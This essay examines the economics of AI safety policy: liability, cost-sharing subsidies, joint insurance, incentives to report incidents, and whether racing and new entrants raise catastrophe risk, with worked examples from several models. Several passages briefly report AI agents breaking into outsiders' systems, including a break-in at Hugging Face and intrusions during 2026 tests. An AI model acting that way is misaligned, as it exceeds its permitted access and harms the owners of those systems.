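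Overconfidence weakens every policy that relies on developers fearing an accident. A developer that thinks its risk is a tenth of the true figure will take a tenth of the care, and correcting this would require a cost share of 99 percent instead of 90. An even more confident developer would ignore both liability and any promise to share its damages. It would still notice a lower price for safety work but see little reason to buy any.

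Small accidents and near misses are more common than catastrophes and can provide some of the missing evidence. Outsiders learned more about how AI agents behave from the break-in at Hugging Face than they could have from years without a catastrophe. How much the government learns from such incidents depends on whether developers report them.

### Developers that affect one another

In the basic theory, one firm's care has no effect on another's. But AI developers learn from one another's safety research, so Trout expects them to do too little of it. Most of this research produces ideas that are easy to copy, and the developer that does it bears the whole cost up front. Much of the field is also so new that it needs basic exploration, which companies tend to leave to others. This expected shortfall adds to the earlier case for subsidizing shared research, and a damage subsidy would not fix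 it.

The race for market share is harder to fix with money. Trout doubts that the heads of the leading developers would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Many startups are losing money quickly and depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so they fear falling behind more than a rare disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern, with falling behind pushing participants to choose unsafe development over safe development.

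A safety subsidy pays for researchers and equipment, but it does not make up for the time a developer in a race loses when it stops to test a model. It may even speed up the race. A developer that already spends $5 billion on safety would receive $4.5 billion under a 90 percent cost share, which it could spend on building a stronger model.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the race matters. In the paper, three developers compete to be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power used to build stronger models, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. If they keep racing but each devotes 25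 percent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the chance falls only to 53.6 percent.

The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the speed in that scenario. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the reason for the gap is more persuasive. Safety knowledge takes time to accumulate, so slower development gives it longer to catch up, while paying for more safety work does not remove any developer's reason to hurry. A slower pace requires a rule that binds everyone, because in the model a single developer that slows down achieves much less.

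A careless AI developer could also damage its rivals' reputations, and they could not sue it for the customers they lost, which is another reason to expect developers to take too little care. Three Mile Island did similar damage to the whole US nuclear industry, and plant owners came to see that an accident at any plant could hurt them all. They set up an institute to inspect every plant, and their jointly owned insurer now requires membership in it and uses its inspections to set premiums.

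It also gives developers a reason to pay for one another's safety, which could replace some of the public money. Trout would require the largest developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that they own together. The insurer could inspect all of them and fund research that no single developer would pay for. Skeptics can reply that Three Mile Island's operator had liability insurance before the accident there. The insurer would also cover only about $20 billion of the harm from a $10 trillion accident, so it would have no direct financial stake in preventing the rest. Its inspections would help prevent that harm only if they also caught the causes of disasters much larger than its cover.

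### Which company in the supply chain to subsidize

Many businesses use AI models that someone else built, so a government also has to decide whose safety work to support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one provider that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business can add its own safety training before competing for customers.

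A business's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*,

where *n* is the provider's safety training, *k* is the business's own and *b* reflects how much accidents cost the business. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general training suits each business less well than its own would. More training of either kind means fewer accidents, at a rate set by *β*.

Each business has a target for total safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. Suppose the target is 10 and the provider's training is worth 4, so each business adds 6. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 6, each business cuts its own contribution to 4 and the total stays at 10. While businesses are adding safety work, the subsidy should go to them, because that raises the target. Once the provider supplies so much that businesses add nothing, the subsidy should go to the provider.

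The provider may do too little because its fees don't capture the full benefit of its work. The businesses together would pay for more, but each bargains alone. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider could solve this, with taxes on the businesses covering part of the cost. Strict safety rules would also raise investment, but they lower profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

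Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. The accidents in the model are smaller errors, such as offensive language or bad advice, that cost businesses money and become predictably less frequent with more training. Catastrophes break the link between safety and profit. If the AI model behind a travel agency's chatbot helped to shut down a power grid, the agency would bear almost none of the cost. For that kind of accident, *b* is close to zero, and the agency would not pay for prevention at any realistic price.

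A cost share can only multiply an incentive that already exists. It works in the $10 trillion example because the owners have $1 trillion to lose. For catastrophic harm, a safety subsidy should therefore probably go to the company that builds the model, which at least risks its own survival, rather than to the businesses that use it.

### When sharing the damages might help

After an AI disaster, victims could wait years for a court to decide who was responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes wide scholarly support for no-fault compensation in such cases, because it is hard to prove what an AI system caused and many companies may have contributed. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement, in which private insurers are part of the government's emergency plan and stand ready to pay immediate relief.

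An explicit promise of public money can also lead companies to take on more responsibility. Trout argues that firms bought more private insurance under the US nuclear and terrorism programs because they knew in advance the limit of their own share of the losses. A government would probably help after a disaster anyway, so it may do better to state the terms beforehand than to let developers guess.

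Victims can be compensated quickly without giving the developer a discount. A public fund could pay them within weeks and then recover the money from the developer, up to everything it owned. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that state-backed funds can leave the public to bear the losses while companies keep the profits. It finds much less support for schemes funded entirely by the state, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

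A better reason for the government to share a developer's damages is to encourage reporting. Suppose a developer discovers that its AI agents have done $100 million of harm to a company that has not noticed, and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company will trace the harm to the developer. Staying silent costs the developer $30 million on average, while reporting costs $100 million. If the government pays 75 percent of the damages from incidents that developers report promptly, reporting costs only $25 million. The developer then has slightly less reason to prevent accidents, but the victim gets paid and everyone else can learn from what happened.

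A fine for hiding accidents could achieve the same thing without public money. In this case, a fine of about $235 million would make hiding an accident more expensive than reporting it. The developer would then expect to pay for all the harm it did, so it would also take more care. But if the chance of being traced were only 1 percent, the fine would have to be nearly $10 billion. The largest developers could pay that, but a small one could not, so the threat would have little effect on it. To get the small developer to report, the government might have to cover 99 percent of the damages. That would reduce safety only slightly, because a developer that expects to escape detection 99 times out of 100 already has almost no financial reason to be careful.

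## Do too few safer AI developers enter the market?

Too few safer AI developers probably enter the market, because each collects only a fraction of the benefit of being safer, even after a subsidy has corrected its level of care. That does not mean there are too few AI developers overall. Some good firms stay out because users keep part of the value they would create and because courts are unpredictable. But firms also have too much incentive to enter, because they can take customers from rivals and leave victims to bear part of the harm they do. Even a safer developer may increase the total danger if it enters without displacing a more dangerous rival.

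### How an industry can have too many firms

The chemical carrier was worth more to its buyers than it could charge them, and too few firms of this kind will tend to enter a market. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) describes an opposite effect, which pushes towards too many firms. Suppose a new AI developer spends $8 billion a year on training a model and earns $10 billion from customers after the cost of serving them, for a profit of $2 billion. If $7 billion of those earnings comes from customers who would have been just as profitable for a rival, the industry has spent $8 billion to gain only $3 billion.

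In general, if *N* firms each sell *q* units at a price *P*, and one more unit costs *c*′ to produce, an extra firm changes society's total gain by about

profit + *N* × (*P* − *c*′) × *dq*/*dN*.

The last factor is the change in each rival's sales, which is negative when the newcomer takes that rival's customers. The newcomer considers only its own profit, so it may enter even when the whole sum is negative.

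In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce. Seven firms enter when three would be best for society, and thirteen enter when five would be best. The excess entry wastes only 7.8 percent of the largest benefit the market could provide in the first case and 5.2 percent in the second. Still, the right policy in such a market is to charge a license fee rather than pay a subsidy.

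When products are identical, free entry can leave a market at most one firm short, but the missing firm can matter a great deal if the market would otherwise have only one. If competition between two firms would push the price down to cost, the second could not recover its set-up costs, so it stays out and the monopoly remains. The loss can be up to a quarter of what the market could yield.

Too few firms may enter when products differ, because a newcomer can't charge for the full value of the variety it adds. According to *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014), entry is always too low when newcomers increase their rivals' sales. An AI developer might do this by publishing research that improves everyone's products. But many users switch easily between chatbots, which suggests that new developers mostly take customers from existing ones. Measuring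 which effect is larger requires detailed data, such as the advertising prices and audience figures from 135 US cities in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*.

These models leave out harm to outsiders, which for AI could outweigh everything else. Suppose a newcomer worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. It could pay for at most $1 trillion of that, so victims would bear an average of $90 billion a year in uncompensated harm. Adding the newcomer would make sense only if its users gained at least that much beyond what they paid, or if it made other developers safer.

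### What courts do to entry

Liability can keep safe firms out of the market if courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, consider firms whose work is worth more to society than they can collect. Some of these firms need extra precautions, while others have designs safe enough to do without them. After an accident, a court can see which precautions a firm took but may misjudge whether it needed more. Suppose a developer with a safe design has a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and a court would wrongly hold it liable after one in five such accidents. The developer then expects to pay an average of $10 million a year in damages for skipping precautions it didn't need. If it would earn less than that before damages, it stays out of the market.

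Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator inspect designs in advance, and that courts reduce or drop damages for firms that pass. Dropping damages is best if the regulator never passes an unsafe design. If it sometimes does, dropping them is still best where even an unsafe firm that takes no precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise, courts should keep some damages to discourage unsafe firms that pass by mistake. By this reasoning, dropping damages might suit vaccines but not airplanes. It would be risky for advanced AI, because regulators cannot yet reliably measure how safe a model is, and a mistake could let in a developer that does far more harm than good.

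Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that the government cannot subsidize firms, partly because many firms would claim that their work benefits everyone. Exempting firms from damages spares taxpayers the cost of a subsidy, but the exempt firms' victims receive no compensation.

Firms with few assets have less to fear from liability, however accurate the courts are. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argue that liability therefore gives small firms an advantage, because they can escape large claims through bankruptcy. When the United States effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would cut back on shipping oil there in their own vessels. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage, and so bear the risk, for a fee of at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of tankers in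 the US trade owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991. Most of that period came before the law, so the law may have caused only a small part of the increase.

This advantage can be large, as the example of the chemical carriers shows. The safer carrier has accident costs of 30 a year if it is rich enough to pay for all the harm it does. The less safe carrier, with only 50 in assets, has accident costs of 18.75, so it could charge its customers 11.25 less and still make the same profit as the safer one.

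Letting fewer and richer firms operate does not fully solve this. Van 't Veld and colleagues find that a monopolist always takes too little care or charges too much. Whether liability helps at all depends on how much more cheaply large firms can prevent accidents than small ones. Training the most capable AI models costs too much for very small firms, but almost anyone can start a business that runs agents on somebody else's model. Liability is therefore more likely to attract judgment-proof firms to running agents than to training those models.

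### More firms, less safety from each

Entry also changes how much safety work existing firms do. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would save a company $1 in expected damages for each customer. A company with 15 million customers would pay for it. If a rival takes half of those customers, each company would save only $7.5 million, so neither would pay for the project.

Daughety and Reinganum's *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* finds the same pattern in a model where firms choose how much to invest in safety and then how much to sell. Each firm invests less in safety as the number of firms grows. But when their products are close substitutes, firms may invest too much, because a firm with lower expected damages can expand and take sales from its rivals.

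The model also includes bystanders, who, unlike customers, cannot reward a firm for being safer. Making the firm liable to bystanders will lead it to invest more in safety only if the investment lowers the total damages it owes them. It might not if the safer product sold so well that many more bystanders were exposed to the remaining risk. Daughety and Reinganum take the number of firms as given, so they can describe how entry affects safety but not how many firms will enter.

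### Why the safer firm stays out

A safety subsidy that leads firms to take the right level of care can still leave the wrong firm in the market. Suppose there is room for only one of two carriers, which both have 50 in assets and would earn the same before accident costs. As before, an accident causes harm of 100, and all sums are in millions of dollars a year. The table compares what accidents and care cost each carrier with what they cost society, including victims and taxpayers.

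| | Safer carrier (*k* = 500) | Less safe carrier (*k* = 1000) | Advantage of the safer carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy: cost to the carrier | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| No subsidy: cost to society | 32.5 | 36.25 | 3.75 |
| 50% of care subsidized: cost to the carrier | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% of care subsidized: cost to society | 30 | 35 | 5 |

Now suppose the safer carrier must spend 3 a year on a training center and a research team before it can prevent accidents cheaply. This spending is worthwhile for society, since the safety advantage is worth 3.75. But the carrier gains only 1.25 from the advantage, so the less safe carrier can outbid it for the place.

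Subsidizing half the cost of care leads whichever carrier enters to take the right amount of care. The safer carrier's own advantage doubles to 2.5, but this is still less than 3, so the less safe carrier enters. The subsidy therefore raises society's loss from having the wrong carrier from 0.75 to 2 (5 − 3).

The shortfall arises because the most the carrier can lose in an accident is half the harm done. Once the subsidy has led the carrier to take the right amount of care, the carrier receives a share *A*/*D* of the social benefit of being safer. For a developer worth $1 trillion that could do $10 trillion of harm, that share is one-tenth. The developer would spend $1 billion on becoming safer only if the benefit to society were at least $10 billion.

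A government could fix this by treating the cost of becoming safer as part of the cost of care. If it also paid half of that fixed cost of 3, the safer carrier would pay 1.5 to gain 2.5 and would win the place. With a 50 percent share, the carrier would choose correctly for any fixed cost up to 5, the advantage to society.

But safety spending is especially hard to identify at a new developer, which may spend its first years on basic research. A tax credit would also do nothing for a new company with no taxable profit unless the government paid the credit in cash. A lump sum would not help either, since it is worth the same to both carriers.

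### Adding a developer or replacing one

The carriers were competing for one place, so the safer one replaced the other. A safer AI developer may instead join the existing ones. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a fourth enters with a 1 percent chance.

| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Three at 2% | 5.9% |
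| Three at 2% and one at 1% | 6.8% |
| Two at 2% and one at 1% | 4.9% |
| One at 1%, and three that become safer, at 1.67% | 5.9% |
| One at 1%, and three that hurry to keep up, at 2.5% | 8.2% |

The newcomer is twice as safe as any other developer, but adding it still increases the danger. To offset the risk it adds, it would have to persuade the other developers to cut their risks by about a sixth, or have a roughly even chance of driving one of them out. If its arrival makes them hurry, the danger grows much faster.

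Independent risks are a strong assumption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead assumes that danger depends only on how far the most advanced developer is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a newcomer adds no danger until it takes the lead. The model has two developers, each of which can race, slow down or pause, while safety research advances at a steady pace that neither controls. A catastrophe would end both developers' profits.

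If the danger from getting ahead of safety research is low, both developers race. If it is high, that is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. At intermediate levels either pattern can persist, so two identical industries could end up with very different risks. Pausing is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before the other responds. It is easier to sustain if developers care about harm to society as well as their own profits, which is an argument for replacing an ordinary developer with a safety-minded one.

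A safer newcomer would do less good in the race that Gan models, where more developers make each one faster. Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a developer accepted it. With *N* developers, that hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth. The first term grows with *N* because each developer considers only its own part of the shared danger. The second grows with *N* because each developer has more rivals to beat.

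| Developers racing | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on stronger models | Length of the most dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures give each developer an equal share of the industry's risk, so a new developer adds no separate source of danger and the increase comes entirely from racing. When Gan instead gives every developer its own fixed risk, some may slow down as others enter, but the total danger still rises in every case from one to five developers. Here too, the direction is more credible than the exact figures.

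Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can then reduce the harm, and "cautious public entry" can too in some circumstances. A public developer partly replaces careless rivals if it hires away their researchers, but mostly adds to the race if it brings in new money and chips.

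### Whom to subsidize

Even if a government cannot choose which developers exist, it might be able to choose which ones to help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) was an early attempt to work out whether it should favor the leader, a laggard or the developer most concerned about safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. The better a developer performs relative to its rivals, the more likely it is to win a prize, but a disaster hurts everyone.

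The answers depend on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a developer spends *S* on safety and *C* on performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

*S*^*α* / *C*^(*θβ*).

The exponents *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and *θ* describes how much performance undermines safety. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 2, a developer with 50 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster lowers them to about 35 to 1 by doubling its spending on both safety and performance. Cheaper computing power for everyone makes disaster more likely in this case, but less likely if *θ* is instead below 1.

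Helping a single developer enough can make disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. This assumes the developer wants only to win. If it also valued more powerful AI for its own sake, it might keep advancing its AI even without competition.

Smaller subsidies are less dependable. When performance strongly conflicts with safety, subsidizing the laggard narrows the gap between competitors, and both cut corners. Subsidizing the leader is better in that case, though no subsidy is best when the conflict is most severe. When the conflict is weak and every developer can cause a disaster, the better choice is to subsidize the laggard, which would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

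Helping the safety-minded developer is an unreliable way to reduce risk. Jensen and colleagues first define the safety-minded developer as the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, the government should help the worried one. If the other developer is only somewhat less worried, the same subsidy often makes things worse, because that developer takes more risks to catch up. If safety-minded instead means expecting a disaster to be worse, it is often better to help the less careful developer. A lead gives that developer less reason to hurry, and its careful rival will cut few corners even if it falls behind.

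Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer on a range of cases but did not prove them. The developers in their model cannot enter or leave the market, so it shows how a subsidy changes a race between existing rivals, not whether it would bring in a safer developer. More importantly, the developers can spend their cheap computing power on anything. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the work, Jensen says that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do much better. Safety-minded developers should find such an audit easier to pass, so the discount would help them without the government having to judge anyone's motives.

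### Lighter rules for newcomers

Governments can also encourage entry by demanding more safety from established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company whose reputation suffers if its AI is not safe enough, and a newcomer that attracts less attention. In this model, making the established company's AI safer also makes it somewhat less useful, so the newcomer can match its performance with less data.

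In their model, the data a newcomer needs grows in proportion to the established company's data raised to a power. With settings based on language models, that power falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as the established company's dataset grows. At 0.75, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. At 0, collecting more data gives the established company no further protection from competition.

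Newcomers have this advantage only because they can be less safe. If the government halves the difference between the two safety requirements, a newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, and in some ranges about 15 times. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety". Their model also does not cover whether a newcomer survives once it grows enough to attract the same scrutiny.

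Lighter rules would therefore increase the number of developers but probably reduce the share that are safer. The Great American AI Act would lighten the rules for small developers by exempting them from its audits. They would save the cost of an audit, but unusually safe ones would lose a chance to prove that they are safe. To attract newcomers without this drawback, a government could hold all developers to the same standard and pay for small developers' audits. An auditor's bill is also much easier to verify than a claim to have done safety research.

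### What safety-minded entrants have done

Supporters say safety-minded developers raise standards across the industry, while critics say these developers speed up the race. The record is short and consists mainly of two companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2021, several of its former employees founded Anthropic with the stated aim of putting safety first.

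In its 2018 charter, OpenAI recognized the danger of adding one more competitor and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Anthropic's founders instead left OpenAI to start a rival, which added a developer to the industry. But Anthropic was partly a replacement, because their departure took skilled people away from OpenAI. Nobody knows how many of Anthropic's later employees and investors would otherwise have joined or funded a competitor.

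Some evidence suggests that safety standards spread from one developer to others. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Governments were then pressing developers for such policies, so the others might have acted without Anthropic's example. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

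They also report the critics' reply that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is now one of those companies. The developers' support has not yet produced a binding limit, and Gan notes that the White House accord does not restrict how fast they develop AI.

There is also considerable evidence that these companies sped up the race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led Google and others to rush out their own chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete to build the most capable models, and only rapid growth could justify the valuation Anthropic has sought. Good intentions have not prevented accidents either. Both companies' models broke into outsiders' systems during tests in 2026.

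The laboratory experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports both sides. Participants responded to their opponent's last move as well as to their position in the race, so caution might spread from one developer to another. But a safety-minded developer that pulls ahead could cancel that effect by making its rivals feel left behind.

This evidence does not show whether Anthropic's rivals cut their risks by one-sixth, the reduction that would offset a newcomer in the earlier example. Published policies and public statements do not measure the size of any reduction, and there is no AI industry without Anthropic for comparison.

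A safety-minded developer could also slow down on its own. In Gan's model, if one of three developers cuts its work on stronger models almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that a common limit would achieve. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown, unless the prize for winning is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps anyway. The prize has to be more than three times as large with three developers and more than eight times as large with four, so a developer can rely less on its rivals to slow down too when there are more of them.
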